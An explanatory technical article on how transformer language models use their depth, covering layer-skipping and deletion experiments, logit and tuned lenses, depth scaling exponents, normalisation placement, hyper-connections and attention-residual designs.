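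The accounts also differ in how depth should affect the loss, the prediction error that training minimises. If ℓ layers have independent errors, the error of their average typically shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near the best possible final state, the additional loss grows with the square of this error:

averaging: loss from limited depth ∝ (1/√ℓ)² = 1/ℓ

For smooth refinement, each step of length 1/ℓ causes an error of about 1/ℓ². The errors of ℓ independent steps typically add up to √ℓ × 1/ℓ², and squaring gives

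smooth refinement: loss from limited depth ∝ (1/ℓ^1.5)² = 1/ℓ³

Doubling the depth would therefore halve this part of the loss under averaging and cut it to one eighth under fully trained smooth refinement. Under composition, the benefit of more layers would depend on the structure of the data.

### Testing the three accounts

The angles at each token provide little support for early stopping. In Pythia-410m, only about 0.4% of tokens have paths that appear to stop changing early, while the other 99.6% keep turning through the middle layers. The early-stopping tokens that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of their documents, which many models treat unusually, rather than simple words. This counts against the version of composition in which easy tokens finish early. It is weaker evidence against composition in general, since a stream can keep changing after the prediction is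 settled, for example to provide information for later tokens.

The contributions of neighbouring layers are only weakly correlated, which is evidence against a smooth path. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained small attention-free residual networks of 6 to 48 layers (the "students") to imitate a 128-layer "teacher" network. When all the teacher's layers shared the same weights, its stream followed a smooth path, and the loss exponent of the well-trained students approached 3. When the teacher's layers had independent random weights, the exponent stayed near 1. In this case, neighbouring contributions in the students were nearly at right angles, much as in Pythia, and the average turn shrank in inverse proportion to depth.

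Composition, in which layers write different features for later layers to combine, would also produce contributions at right angles to one another. The test therefore distinguishes averaging from smooth refinement better than it distinguishes averaging from composition.

To measure the effect of depth on real language models, Liu and colleagues used losses from DeepMind's Chinchilla study (2022), which trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted

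L = c_m / m^α_m + c_ℓ / ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D / D^α_D + L₀

where m is the width, ℓ the number of layers, D the number of training tokens, and L₀ the loss that would remain in any case. After they excluded the 40 points with the highest losses, 203 remained. The fitted depth exponent α_ℓ was 1.2 ± 0.3. Replacing ℓ with ℓ − 2, because the first and last layers behave differently, gave 1.1 ± 0.2. Both values are close to the 1 that averaging predicts and far from 3.

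The depth exponent is probably less certain than these numbers suggest. In the Chinchilla models, depth rises with width, roughly as m^0.67, so a depth term with exponent 1.2 behaves like a width term with exponent 0.8. This is close to the fitted width exponent of 0.98, which makes the two terms hard to separate. When Liu and colleagues refitted the equation on 200 random resamples of the data, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. That spread is much narrower than the original ± 0.3, and it has a different centre. The low average error of 0.4% on held-out points does not confirm the exponent, because moving some of the loss from the depth term to the width term would hardly change the predictions.

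An exponent near 1 would not prove averaging, because smooth refinement also gave an exponent near 1 in the small networks when training was incomplete. This happened when the teacher put most of its probability on a few outputs. Liu and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their fit, since they are interested in how loss depends on depth after training has converged, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out other mechanisms with the same signs. The loss data and the angles also come from different models.

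They do allow for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of similar layers perform different functions and averaging happens within each group. They gave Pythia-12b a prompt about the Space Needle that should continue with "Seattle", corrupted the embeddings of the landmark's name, and then restored intermediate stream vectors one at a time. They found two groups of layers where restoring a vector could recover the answer. In their interpretation, the earlier group retrieves facts about the landmark, and the later one extracts the city. This is only one prompt, but several groups with different functions would fit the change of sign in Llama 3.1 70B better than middle layers that all did the same thing.

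### How much accumulation explains

If accumulation were the only cause, most of the decline would come in the early layers. In the square-root reference case, the relative norm has already fallen to 0.25 by layer 16, and it falls only from 0.18 to 0.14 between layers 30 and 50. Llama 3.1 70B shows nearly the opposite pattern, with a relative norm that stays steady at first and then drops sharply around the middle layers. Its early layers must therefore produce larger outputs as the stream grows, while the outputs of later layers do not grow as fast as the stream.

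Weight decay could explain why later layers change the stream less, but it normally applies to all layers alike, so it doesn't obviously explain a sudden change in the middle of the model.

Growth of the stream lowers the relative norms of attention and the MLP within a layer by about the same factor, so if attention's relative norm drops further, its output must have become shorter compared with the MLP's. The changes in alignment also need a separate explanation, because the reference case has an alignment of zero at every layer. The rise in the last few layers and the stronger late layers of Qwen 3 32B need separate explanations too.

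Accumulation also explains only part of the difference between deep and shallow models. In the reference case, the middle layers would turn the stream by an average of 29 degrees in a 6-layer model and 18 degrees in a 24-layer model. If the turn were inversely proportional to depth, it would fall to a quarter, about 7 degrees. The contributions in deeper Pythia models must therefore be smaller relative to the stream, or point more along it, than accumulation alone requires. Most deeper Pythia models are also wider, so depth may not be the only cause.

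Figliolia and Millidge trained standard models with 18 to 40 layers, making the deeper ones narrower to keep the number of parameters fixed. The total turn, summed over all layers, grew with depth but less than proportionally. This agrees better with the reference case than with strict inverse proportion, under which the total turn of the middle layers would stay nearly constant. When they changed the design so that each contribution scales with the stream, the total turn grew about linearly with depth. This supports accumulation as one cause of the weaker layers, although the new design also removes the part of each contribution that points along the stream.

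Accumulation seems to explain more of the similarity between states of the stream than of the similarity between contributions. Gahtan and colleagues found that D_eff, a score based on the similarity between all pairs of layers, is nearly the same in trained models and models with random weights when divided by the number of layers.

Training can also change how much later layers do. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, studied models that start shallow and gain layers in the middle during training. These models used their depth more effectively than models that had all their layers from the start, and their residual streams had a different structure. Adding many contributions to one vector therefore doesn't have to produce a weak second half. Changing the residual connection can also have an effect. *DepthBench* (2026) found larger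 and less even changes of direction across depth in two designs that do this.

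## Does a small change mean that a layer matters little?

Relative norm, alignment and angle measure what a layer adds to the stream, but not how the rest of the model responds. A small contribution can determine the prediction if the output matrix or a later layer is sensitive to its direction. If neither is, or if a later layer cancels the contribution, even a large one can have no effect.

Suppose the final stream is (10, 0, 0), and the sign of the second entry determines which of two tokens the model predicts. A layer that adds (0, 0.1, 0) determines the prediction with a relative norm of only 0.01, while a layer that adds (0, 0, 5) has a relative norm of 0.5 and does not affect it.

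### How well size predicts importance

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that a layer can be essential even if it barely changes the direction of the residual stream. They score each layer by one minus the cosine between the streams that enter and leave it, a common criterion for choosing which layers to remove from a model. For any dataset without repeated inputs and any positive score, however small, they construct a transformer that answers every input correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score. Removing this layer makes every answer wrong, because later layers amplify its small change. Other layers make large changes, but to entries of the stream that the prediction doesn't use.

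Such a network may not resemble a trained one, so they also removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and tested them on ten datasets. Layer 16 of OLMo barely turns the stream, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average. Across the 28 middle layers, the correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, so removing a layer that turns the stream more tends to lower accuracy more. Squaring the correlations shows that the turn accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variance in that change. The correlations exclude the first two and last two layers, which clearly matter and would have strengthened them.

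*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) also reports a weak correlation (0.265) between relative norm and the damage from removal in a Falcon model. The correlation was stronger in a Qwen model. Growth of the whole residual stream had almost no correlation with robustness to layer removal in the survey of 43 models.

Even vectors of equal length can have very different effects. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that moved a disturbed model's stream towards its undisturbed state, by the same distance at each of six layers. The correction improved the model's answer margin by 0.023 at layer 40 and by 0.465 at layer 54. Its direction also differed between layers, so the result does not separate the effects of layer and direction. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares length and direction at a single layer. Changing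 only the stream's length altered the output about a tenth as much as changing only its direction, as expected if later sublayers normalise their input.

### Skipping a layer step by step

Layer skipping measures a layer's effect directly. Csordás and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Run a prompt through the model and record the stream hₗ at every layer.
2. Run the same prompt again without layer s, so that the stream passes it unchanged: h̄ₛ₊₁ = h̄ₛ. The bar marks vectors from the second run.
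3. For every later layer l, compare its contributions in the two runs:

relative change = ‖(hₗ₊₁ − hₗ) − (h̄ₗ₊₁ − h̄ₗ)‖ / ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖

4. Take the largest value over all tokens and prompts.

If layer l adds (3, 0) in the first run and (3, 1.5) in the second, the relative change is 0.5. It would be 1 if the layer added nothing in the second run, and 2 if it added (−3, 0). To measure the effect on the prediction, Csordás and colleagues calculate ‖y − ȳ‖, the Euclidean distance between the two runs' output probabilities. This distance reaches its maximum of √2 when one run gives all the probability to one token and the other run gives it all to a different token.

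In a second version, they skip the layer for tokens up to a randomly chosen one and measure the effect only on later tokens. The change can reach those tokens only through attention in later layers, so this version tests whether the layer computes something that later positions use.

Skipping a layer sets its contribution to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Suppose a layer adds (5, 0) at every token, plus a small part that depends on the token. Later layers have adapted to the constant (5, 0), so skipping the layer may do damage mainly by removing it. Replacing the contribution with its average over many tokens would remove only the part that varies between tokens. A comparison between models should therefore use the same replacement in both.

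### The split result in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues found that the two halves of Llama 3.1 70B differ in some effects but not others. The table describes their plots in words.

| Effect of skipping a layer on | First-half layer | Second-half layer |
|---|---|---|
| later layers, all tokens | strong | weak |
| later layers, future tokens only | strong | almost none, except for a few layers at the very top |
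| predictions, all tokens | strong | about as strong |
| predictions, future tokens only | strong | much weaker |

Skipping a late layer changes the current prediction but has little effect on what later layers add. The layer's contribution must therefore reach the output mostly through the residual stream, without much further processing. Csordás and colleagues conclude that late layers do important but mostly independent work on the current prediction, and that they don't compute intermediate results for later tokens.

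Some of this difference follows from the architecture. The last layer cannot affect future tokens inside the model, because no attention sublayer comes after it. But in the middle of an 80-layer model, about 40 attention sublayers still follow, so a lack of later attention sublayers doesn't explain why the effect on future tokens is already so weak there.

They use the maximum instead of the mean because a late layer might matter only rarely, when a token requires a deep computation. If skipping a layer causes a relative change of 0.9 at one token in a hundred and 0.01 at the others, the mean is only 0.019, which doesn't reveal the large change. A low maximum is therefore strong evidence that a layer had little effect anywhere in the sample, although ten math problems may not include every rare case. A high maximum is weaker evidence, because it can come from a single token. The claim that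 late layers affect the current prediction "about as much" as early ones is true of their largest effects, but not necessarily of their typical effects.

The pattern also appears in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. Instruction tuning somewhat increased the effect of all layers on future predictions in the 70B model, but the contrast between the halves remained. The pattern is weaker in Qwen 3. In Qwen 3 32B, late layers have little effect on future predictions, but early layers also seem to build little on one another's results from previous tokens. Their results accumulate until about layer 40, where the model starts to combine information across tokens.

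Hu and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Qwen2.5 models have less influence, with similar curves at every size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports the same broad trend for protein models, which process amino acid sequences instead of text. Protein models that do not generate sequences from left to right also have a region of weak layers near the beginning.

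### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions without retraining. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already found that deleting any layer except the first hardly raised perplexity.

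Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in both families. The models spread their probability over many tokens rather than repeating one. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. On three benchmarks of commonsense, science and word prediction, changing the middle layers again did much less harm than changing the first and last layers.

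In the middle layers, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deletion. After a swap, the layer that was second no longer receives the first's contribution, but both contributions still reach the rest of the model. If the second layer depended heavily on the first, the swap should do much more damage. The result therefore fits the weak dependence between late layers in Llama 3.1 70B, though Lad and colleagues found this result throughout the middle of the network.

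They suggest that the residual stream lets a model spread its work over many short paths, so losing one path does limited damage. GPT-2 may tolerate deletion better than Pythia because its layers are smaller and because dropout during training encouraged this redundancy.

The layers a model can do without also depend on the input. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) describes a method that chooses which layers to skip or repeat for each input. It almost never skipped the earliest layers. In smaller models, it mostly skipped layers in a narrow middle region, while in larger models it skipped layers spread over the middle and late parts.

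### How far back does a layer need to read?

Deleting a layer removes its contribution for all later layers. Joseph Miller instead tested how long contributions remain useful. He modified GPT-2 XL so that each sublayer received only the sum of the most recent outputs, and varied how far back this sum reached (the horizon). At the shortest horizons, the model's loss was almost 9, compared with 3.14 for the unmodified model. The loss fell smoothly as the horizon grew, most steeply between horizons of 10 and 25.

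Layers in GPT-2 XL therefore still use contributions from more than ten layers back, even though the residual stream's growth of 4.5% per layer has by then lowered their relative length by about a third.

The horizon beyond which older outputs stop mattering is hard to read from this curve, because longer horizons also restrict fewer layers. With a horizon of 25, roughly the first half of the 48 layers still receive all their normal input, which accounts for part of the improvement. Applying every horizon only to the same set of late layers would avoid this problem. GPT-2 small seemed to have too few layers to show a horizon.

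### From intermediate stream to prediction

The logit lens turns an intermediate stream into a prediction in one step:

logit lens: logits = W_U Norm(hₗ)

where W_U is the output matrix. In Llama 3.1 70B, the shift towards the final prediction begins at about the layer where skipping stops having much effect on future tokens, so the two methods agree.

But the logit lens assumes that intermediate layers use the same directions as the last one. If they do not, the lens can miss information that is already in the stream. The tuned lens adds a learned matrix Aₗ and shift bₗ for each layer:

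tuned lens: logits = W_U Norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Researchers train Aₗ and bₗ to make the result match the final prediction as closely as possible. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied this lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the first layer of Pythia, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third at the last layer. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these early guesses. The lens itself may favour frequent tokens when the stream contains little information, because they are the safest guess.

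On multiple-choice questions, the valid options become the top predictions in the first half of the network, and the model chooses between them in the second half. Gupta and colleagues checked this in Pythia 6.9B by copying the residual stream from a sentiment question into a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the stream at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later layer. The set of possible answers is therefore fixed by that later layer, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the lens. The evidence that the model chooses between them only in later layers comes mainly from the lens.

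A large divergence between a layer's logit-lens prediction and the final prediction does not mean that the layer is important. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* found that this divergence did not predict the damage from removing a component in either Qwen or Falcon.

### Comparing effects across models

Effects on the output are easier to compare across models than activation norms because the output means the same thing in every model, whatever the scale of its residual stream. Individual logits are less suitable because only the differences between them affect the probabilities.

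Vocabulary still affects the comparison. Two models that assign the same probability to a passage have the same total loss, say 12. If one splits the passage into three tokens and the other into four, their losses per token are 4 and 3. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference.

The starting point matters too. An increase of 1 in the difference between two tokens' logits raises the probability of the favoured token from 50% to 73%, but only from 99% to 99.6%. The same contribution can therefore seem less important in a more confident model. For accuracy, Hinostroza and colleagues subtract the score r expected from random guessing:

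relevance = 1 − max(accuracy without the layer − r, 0) / (accuracy with the layer − r)

This works only if the full model does better than chance. With four options, r is 25%. A fall from 85% to 55% and a fall from 45% to 35% both give a relevance of 0.5, because each model loses half its advantage over guessing.

Rescaling cannot remove the effect of compensation. Suppose a layer adds 2 to the correct token's logit, and a later layer adds 1.5 more than usual when the earlier one is skipped. Skipping the earlier layer then lowers the logit by only 0.5. Skipping a layer measures the loss that remains after later layers compensate, and some models compensate better than others. Hinostroza and colleagues also found that removing one layer can make another more or less important, so the effect of removing several layers is not the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

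### Underused or necessary?

Csordás and colleagues argue that late layers seem wasteful because most practical tasks need only the few most likely tokens, but the models spend half their layers adjusting the whole distribution. In one test, they replaced a token's residual stream with an average stream at different layers. For a simple arithmetic prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, this affected the answer until about the middle of the network and had little effect in later layers. They also averaged the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's effect on future tokens, and found that this average was no higher for harder math problems or for questions that combine more facts.

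Removing many layers can also do little harm on some tasks. Hinostroza and colleagues removed 22% of the layers of Llama 3 8B and kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, compared with 79% for the full model, but they chose the layers by their effect on that task. A layer that seems unused on one task may be necessary on another. In OLMo, removing layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on a math dataset but by only 1% on a coding dataset.

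How much a layer seems to matter also depends on how researchers score the answers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When they compared the probabilities of the given options, only the earliest layers seemed critical. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and late layers also caused large losses. On GSM8K, removing certain single layers of Qwen3 8B, including layers 23 and 35 of 36, lowered accuracy, in the worst case by more than 50 percentage points. Layer 23 is the more informative case, because layer 35 is at the very end, where both sides would expect a strong effect.

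Song and colleagues take these losses as evidence that reasoning needs the deeper layers, but small errors in refinement could also cause the losses. If removing a layer changes one chosen token in a hundred, and the changes are independent, a 200-token answer stays the same only 13% of the time. Not every change would make the answer wrong, but one wrong digit can make later steps wrong too.

This also explains why late layers can affect future tokens only a little in one experiment and a lot in another. Csordás and colleagues keep the text fixed, so they measure only the influence that passes through the model's internal vectors. When a model writes its own text, a late layer can change the next token, which then becomes part of the input to every later step.

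The evidence therefore supports independent refinement better than it supports the claim that late layers are unnecessary. Whether refinement is a good use of so many layers is a separate question. Across 132 base models, Csordás and colleagues found that greater depth predicted better performance even after they accounted for width, so the additional layers seem to have some benefit. Small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps of a calculation, so transformers can learn to use depth this way.

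Retraining after deletion helps distinguish layers that the rest of the model can replace from layers it cannot. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from models and then briefly fine-tuned them. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the models scored 60.5 when the researchers chose the layers by accuracy and 59.6 when they chose them by cosine similarity. Removing layers at random worked almost as well. The choice of layers mattered much more when half were removed, with scores of 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random removal.

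## How do normalisation and the design of the residual connection affect the comparison?

Most of the measurements so far come from pre-norm models, where subtracting the stream before a sublayer from the stream after it gives exactly what the sublayer added. BERT, OLMo-2 and Gemma 2 normalise in other places, and some recent models have no single stream. In these models, the same subtraction can give a different quantity, or one with no clear meaning.

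### Four placements of the normalisation

Let h be the stream entering a sublayer, h′ the stream leaving it, F the sublayer (attention or an MLP), and N a normalisation. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) writes out the updates for pre-norm, post-norm and peri-norm. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) also covers output norm.

| Placement | Update | What h′ − h gives | Where to read the contribution |
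|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | h′ = h + F(N(h)) | the sublayer's output | at the sublayer's output |
| Output norm | h′ = h + N(F(h)) | the normalised output | after the normalisation |
| Peri-norm | h′ = h + N₂(F(N₁(h))) | the normalised output | after N₂ |
| Post-norm | h′ = N(h + F(h)) | a mixture of the output and the rescaling | at the sublayer's output, before the addition |

Post-norm rescales the old stream together with the new contribution. For example, if h = (1, 1), the sublayer output is (2, 0), and the RMSNorm has a learned scale of one, the sum is (3, 1), which the normalisation shrinks to h′ = (1.34, 0.45). Subtracting h from h′ gives (0.34, −0.55), so the second entry falls even though the sublayer added nothing to it. The true contribution has a relative norm of 1.41 and an alignment of +0.71, but the difference has a relative norm of 0.46 and an alignment of −0.23.

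The negative sign would appear whatever the sublayer did. If all states have the same length, the difference between two of them has an alignment of −sin(θ/2) with the first, where θ is the angle between them, and this is never positive. The angle is still usable in this example because the normalisation changes only the length of the states. A learned scale that differs between entries, or LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean, would also change their direction.

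Repeated rescaling also shrinks the contributions of earlier sublayers. If every output is as long as the stream and at right angles to it, each normalisation divides the earlier contributions by √2. After ten more sublayers, a contribution has 1/32 of its original length, whereas in a pre-norm stream it would keep its full length.

Output norm and peri-norm leave the old stream unchanged, so subtracting the stream before a sublayer from the stream after it gives the sublayer's normalised output, but not its raw output. With a learned scale of one, the raw outputs (0.03, 0.04) and (3, 4) are both added to the stream as (0.85, 1.13). Apart from the effect of the learned scale, the sublayer adds a vector of the same length at every token, so its relative norm varies between tokens mainly because the stream's length does. Figliolia and Millidge point out that fixing the length can harm attention,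 since the length of an attention output may carry information.

The names of these placements differ between papers, so the update formula is a safer guide than the name. Srivastava and Kanan list OLMo-2 under "Post-Norm", but their footnote gives its update as x + Norm(f(x)), which is output norm. Taken literally, the label implies that the stream keeps a constant length, but OLMo-2's stream grows, though less than that of other families. *DepthBench* calls peri-norm "Sandwich-LN". Figliolia and Millidge describe peri-norm as a combination of pre-norm and post-norm, so their "post-norm" sometimes refers to normalising the sublayer's output.

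Some post-norm variants also multiply the old stream by a constant before the addition:

DeepNorm: h′ = N(αh + F(h))

KEEL: h′ = N(αh + F(N(h)))

In the versions that *DepthBench* tests, α is 2.83 for a 32-layer DeepNorm model and 64 (the number of sublayers) for a 32-layer KEEL model. Trochelmann and colleagues show that only the ratio between the two scales affects the result, because the normalisation divides out any common factor. The relative norm should therefore be calculated as ‖F‖ / (α‖h‖). In the KEEL model, a sublayer output with the same norm as the stream has a relative norm of 1/64 rather than 1.

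### Several streams instead of one

Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones, four in *DepthBench*. If the columns of a matrix H hold the streams, one sublayer's update is

H′ = HA + F(N(Hα)) βᵀ

The sublayer's input is a sum of the streams, weighted by the vector α. The matrix A mixes the old streams with one another, and the vector β sets how much of the sublayer's output goes into each stream. These weights are partly learned constants and partly computed from the current token.

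With more than one stream, "before" and "after" are no longer one pair of vectors. For example, two streams might start as (10, 0) and (0, 10). A replaces each with their average, (5, 5), and the sublayer then adds (0, 2) to the first stream only, which leaves (5, 7) and (5, 5). The first stream has changed by (−5, 7) and the second by (5, −5), and neither change resembles the sublayer's output.

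In this case, the change in the sum of the streams, from (10, 10) to (10, 12), recovers the output. Mixing leaves the sum unchanged because each row of A sums to one. A constrained version called mHC (manifold-constrained hyper-connections) requires the rows and columns of A to sum approximately to one, so the sum of its streams changes by the sublayer's output times the sum of the weights in β. Ordinary hyper-connections lack this constraint, so mixing alone can change the sum. Even in mHC, the sublayer reads its own weighted combination of the streams rather than their sum.

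### Reading a mixture of earlier outputs

Attention residuals dispense with the running sum. Each sublayer reads a weighted average of the embedding v₀ and the outputs v₁, …, vₖ of all the sublayers before it:

x = w₀v₀ + w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ

Every sublayer has its own learned query vector. The dot product of this query with each normalised vᵢ gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. In a model with 24 layers, the final readout mixes 49 vectors, one for the embedding and one for each of the 48 sublayers.

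When each sublayer reads a weighted average of earlier outputs, successive inputs can differ greatly even if the sublayer between them has no effect. Suppose the available vectors are (10, 0) and (0, 10). One sublayer weights them 0.9 and 0.1 and reads (9, 1). The next weights them 0.1 and 0.9, with almost no weight on the newest output, and reads about (1, 9). The change in weights alone turns the input by 77 degrees. A weighted average also cannot be longer than the longest vector in it, so a growth factor computed from these inputs does not measure accumulation.

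Block AttnRes, a variant that uses fewer computing resources, groups the layers into about eight blocks, adds up the outputs within each block, and mixes the block totals. *DepthBench* calls the version that mixes every output separately Full AttnRes. It also reports that the large models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 are adopting related designs, so the problem is not limited to small experimental models.

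### Quantities that remain comparable

In every design, a sublayer still reads one vector and outputs one vector. What differs is how much of that output later sublayers receive. *DepthBench* expresses this as a path weight w(i→l), the factor by which sublayer i's output enters the input of a later sublayer l, before normalisation:

- pre-norm: w(i→l) = 1
- Full AttnRes: the softmax weight that sublayer l gives to output i
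- hyper-connections: w(i→l) = βᵢᵀ Aᵢ₊₁ ⋯ Aₗ₋₁ αₗ

The relative norm of an output at a later sublayer l is the length of the output multiplied by its path weight, divided by the length of l's input. This measure has the same meaning in all three designs, but its value depends on l. In a pre-norm model, every later sublayer receives the output in full, but with attention residuals the output can have a weight of 0.5 at one later sublayer and almost 0 at another.

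With Block AttnRes, the *DepthBench* models give almost no weight to the current running sum before the first block total becomes available, and keep reading the embedding. This lasts for 2 layers in the 16-layer model and 8 layers in the 32-layer model. Sublayers in these layers may output long vectors, but because of the low weight, those vectors have almost no effect on the inputs of their immediate successors.

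Measuring the change in loss after skipping or swapping layers doesn't require defining the stream, but using the logit lens requires choosing a vector. *DepthBench* applies the lens to the stream in pre-norm models, to the sum of the four streams in models with hyper-connections, and to the mixture that the next sublayer reads in models with attention residuals. The resulting curves therefore do not come from equivalent vectors.

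### What each placement does before training

The placement of the normalisation also affects how strongly a layer can act. Everett analyses this with derivatives of each block's output with respect to its input. For a block that adds its output to an unchanged stream, the derivative is

∂h′/∂h = I + J

The identity matrix I represents the skip connection, which passes the stream through unchanged, and J describes how the sublayer's output responds to a small change in the stream. The branch-to-skip ratio is r = ‖J‖ / ‖I‖, using Frobenius norms. This ratio compares sensitivities, whereas the relative norm compares lengths, so a sublayer that added the same long vector to every input would have a large relative norm but a branch-to-skip ratio of zero.

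In a pre-norm network with random weights, the stream's length grows as in the square-root reference case. Normalisation divides each block's input by this length, so a given change in the stream affects later blocks less, and r falls as 1/√l. Post-norm resets the stream's length at every block, so r stays constant. With output norm, the stream grows and r falls, as in pre-norm.

Both patterns have a cost. The derivative of the whole pre-norm network is the product of all the factors I + J, and multiplying it out gives one term for every possible path:

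(I + J_L) ⋯ (I + J₁) = I + (terms with one J) + (terms with two J's) + …

When r is small, the terms with few J's dominate, and the network behaves like a collection of shallow networks. This resembles the ensemble averaging that Liu and colleagues inferred from Pythia. When r stays large, the long products dominate. Each additional matrix in a product can remove directions, so in a deep network a change in the input affects the output along only a few directions.

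Everett measured this loss as the effective rank of the whole network's derivative. As depth increased, the rank levelled off under pre-norm but collapsed under post-norm. Differentiating the normalisation removes a direction at each block, which could have caused the collapse. To test this, Everett rescaled the stream in the same way but kept that direction in the derivative, and the rank collapsed just as before. The constant ratio is therefore the better explanation.

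The effective rank also predicted which networks could learn. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, pre-norm networks trained successfully at every tested depth and initial weight scale. The accuracy of post-norm networks fell towards chance (10%) where their effective rank had dropped to 1–2% of the width. Output norm gave results similar to pre-norm.

These networks contain only MLP blocks, and most of the measurements were taken before training. Everett also checked the scaling argument's assumptions on GPT-2 Small and Medium, before and after training. Even so, 1/√l is better treated as a starting point than as a prediction for released models, because their streams often grow much faster than √l.

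### Ten designs trained under the same conditions

*DepthBench* trains ten designs from scratch on the same web text. All have the same kind of attention and MLP sublayers and about 400 million parameters, and each uses the learning rate that worked best for it in a sweep. The models range from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640, so deeper models are also narrower. The question is therefore whether a fixed number of parameters is better used for depth or for width.

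The table gives the validation loss at two depths and two measurements of the 32-layer models.

| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Late pairs with strong dependence | Late pairs sensitive to swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | about 1% | about 8% |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | about 16% | about 46% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | about 7% | about 35% |

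Going from 16 to 32 layers raised the pre-norm model's perplexity by about 2% and lowered that of the two alternatives by about 3%. Both alternatives kept improving up to 70 layers. The normalisation variants, including peri-norm, DeepNorm and KEEL, had weak or inconsistent trends and did best at shallow or intermediate depths.

Narrower models use fewer parameters for their embeddings, which leaves more for the layers. To check that this did not cause the result, *DepthBench* also held the number of parameters in the layers alone at about 300 million, and the trend remained. The comparison does not hold computation constant, since processing a 4,096-token sequence takes about 3.0 trillion operations in the shallowest model and 4.4 trillion in the deepest.

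The last two columns of the table cover pairs of layers in the last three quarters of the network. A pair has strong dependence if skipping the earlier layer changes the later one's update by more than 45%, measured with the formula from Csordás and colleagues' skipping experiments. It is sensitive to swapping if swapping the two layers changes the loss by more than 15%, or about 0.4 here. The percentages in both columns depend on these cutoffs.

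The swapping result is easier to compare across designs than the dependence scores, because it uses only the loss. The dependence formula uses the difference between successive states. With attention residuals, *DepthBench* defines a state for its angle measurements as the output of the mixing step. If the dependence scores use the same definition, some of the 16% could come from changes in the mixing weights rather than in what the layers compute. The larger turns that *DepthBench* found in this design could also come partly from the mixing weights.

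Some layers remained dispensable even in models that used depth better. *DepthBench* removed single layers and tested the models on easy science questions. Models with hyper-connections behaved almost the same as pre-norm models: removing the first layer hurt performance a lot, while removing most later layers hurt it modestly. Full AttnRes was sensitive to the removal of more layers, especially the first and the last. In the logit lens, the predictions of pre-norm and hyper-connection models approached the final prediction smoothly, while those of Full AttnRes moved towards it and away again.

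The results for DeepNorm and KEEL fit Everett's analysis. Both multiply the old stream by a large constant, which keeps the branch-to-skip ratio from falling with depth but makes it small at every layer. Models using them remained trainable at these depths, but their late layers depended on one another no more than those of pre-norm models.

The constrained variant mHC also lost the advantage in the deepest models and had its lowest loss at 24 layers. Repeated averaging makes the four streams increasingly alike. *DepthBench* multiplied all the mixing matrices of a forward pass and calculated the effective rank of the product, which can be at most 4. The effective rank was 2.53–2.81 for hyper-connections but only 1.44–1.65 for mHC. An mHC model may therefore be closer to a single-stream model than its four streams suggest.

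The evidence at larger scale is mixed. Full AttnRes improved with depth at every size from 200 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Hyper-connections also improved with depth in smaller models, but one run at 500 million failed because its gradients exploded, and models at 1.6 billion showed no clear benefit from depth. All models at 1.6 billion used one standard learning rate without a new sweep, so an unsuitable learning rate could explain the missing benefit.

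### Fixing how far each layer can turn the stream

The norm-agnostic network that Figliolia and Millidge trained keeps a single stream but stores its length separately from its direction. Write the stream as h = ρn, where n has length √d and ρ is a number. The update is

h′ = ρ(n + αm·u)

To get u, the model removes the part of the sublayer's output that points along n and rescales the rest to length √d. The model learns a number α for each sublayer, and m, between 0 and 1, depends on the stream's current direction. The growth factor is √(1 + α²m²), and the stream turns by arctan(αm). For example, if αm is 0.2, the stream turns by 11.3 degrees and becomes 2% longer.

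This formula fixes two of the usual measures. The alignment is 0 at every sublayer, and the relative norm is αm. Because the alignment in such a network is 0 regardless of what the network learns, measuring it reveals nothing about the effect of training, but the same value in a pre-norm model would be an empirical finding.

In a pre-norm model, the final normalisation removes the stream's length. But in the norm-agnostic network, a longer stream gives a more confident prediction, because the logits are the cosines between the final direction and the token embeddings, multiplied by ρ.

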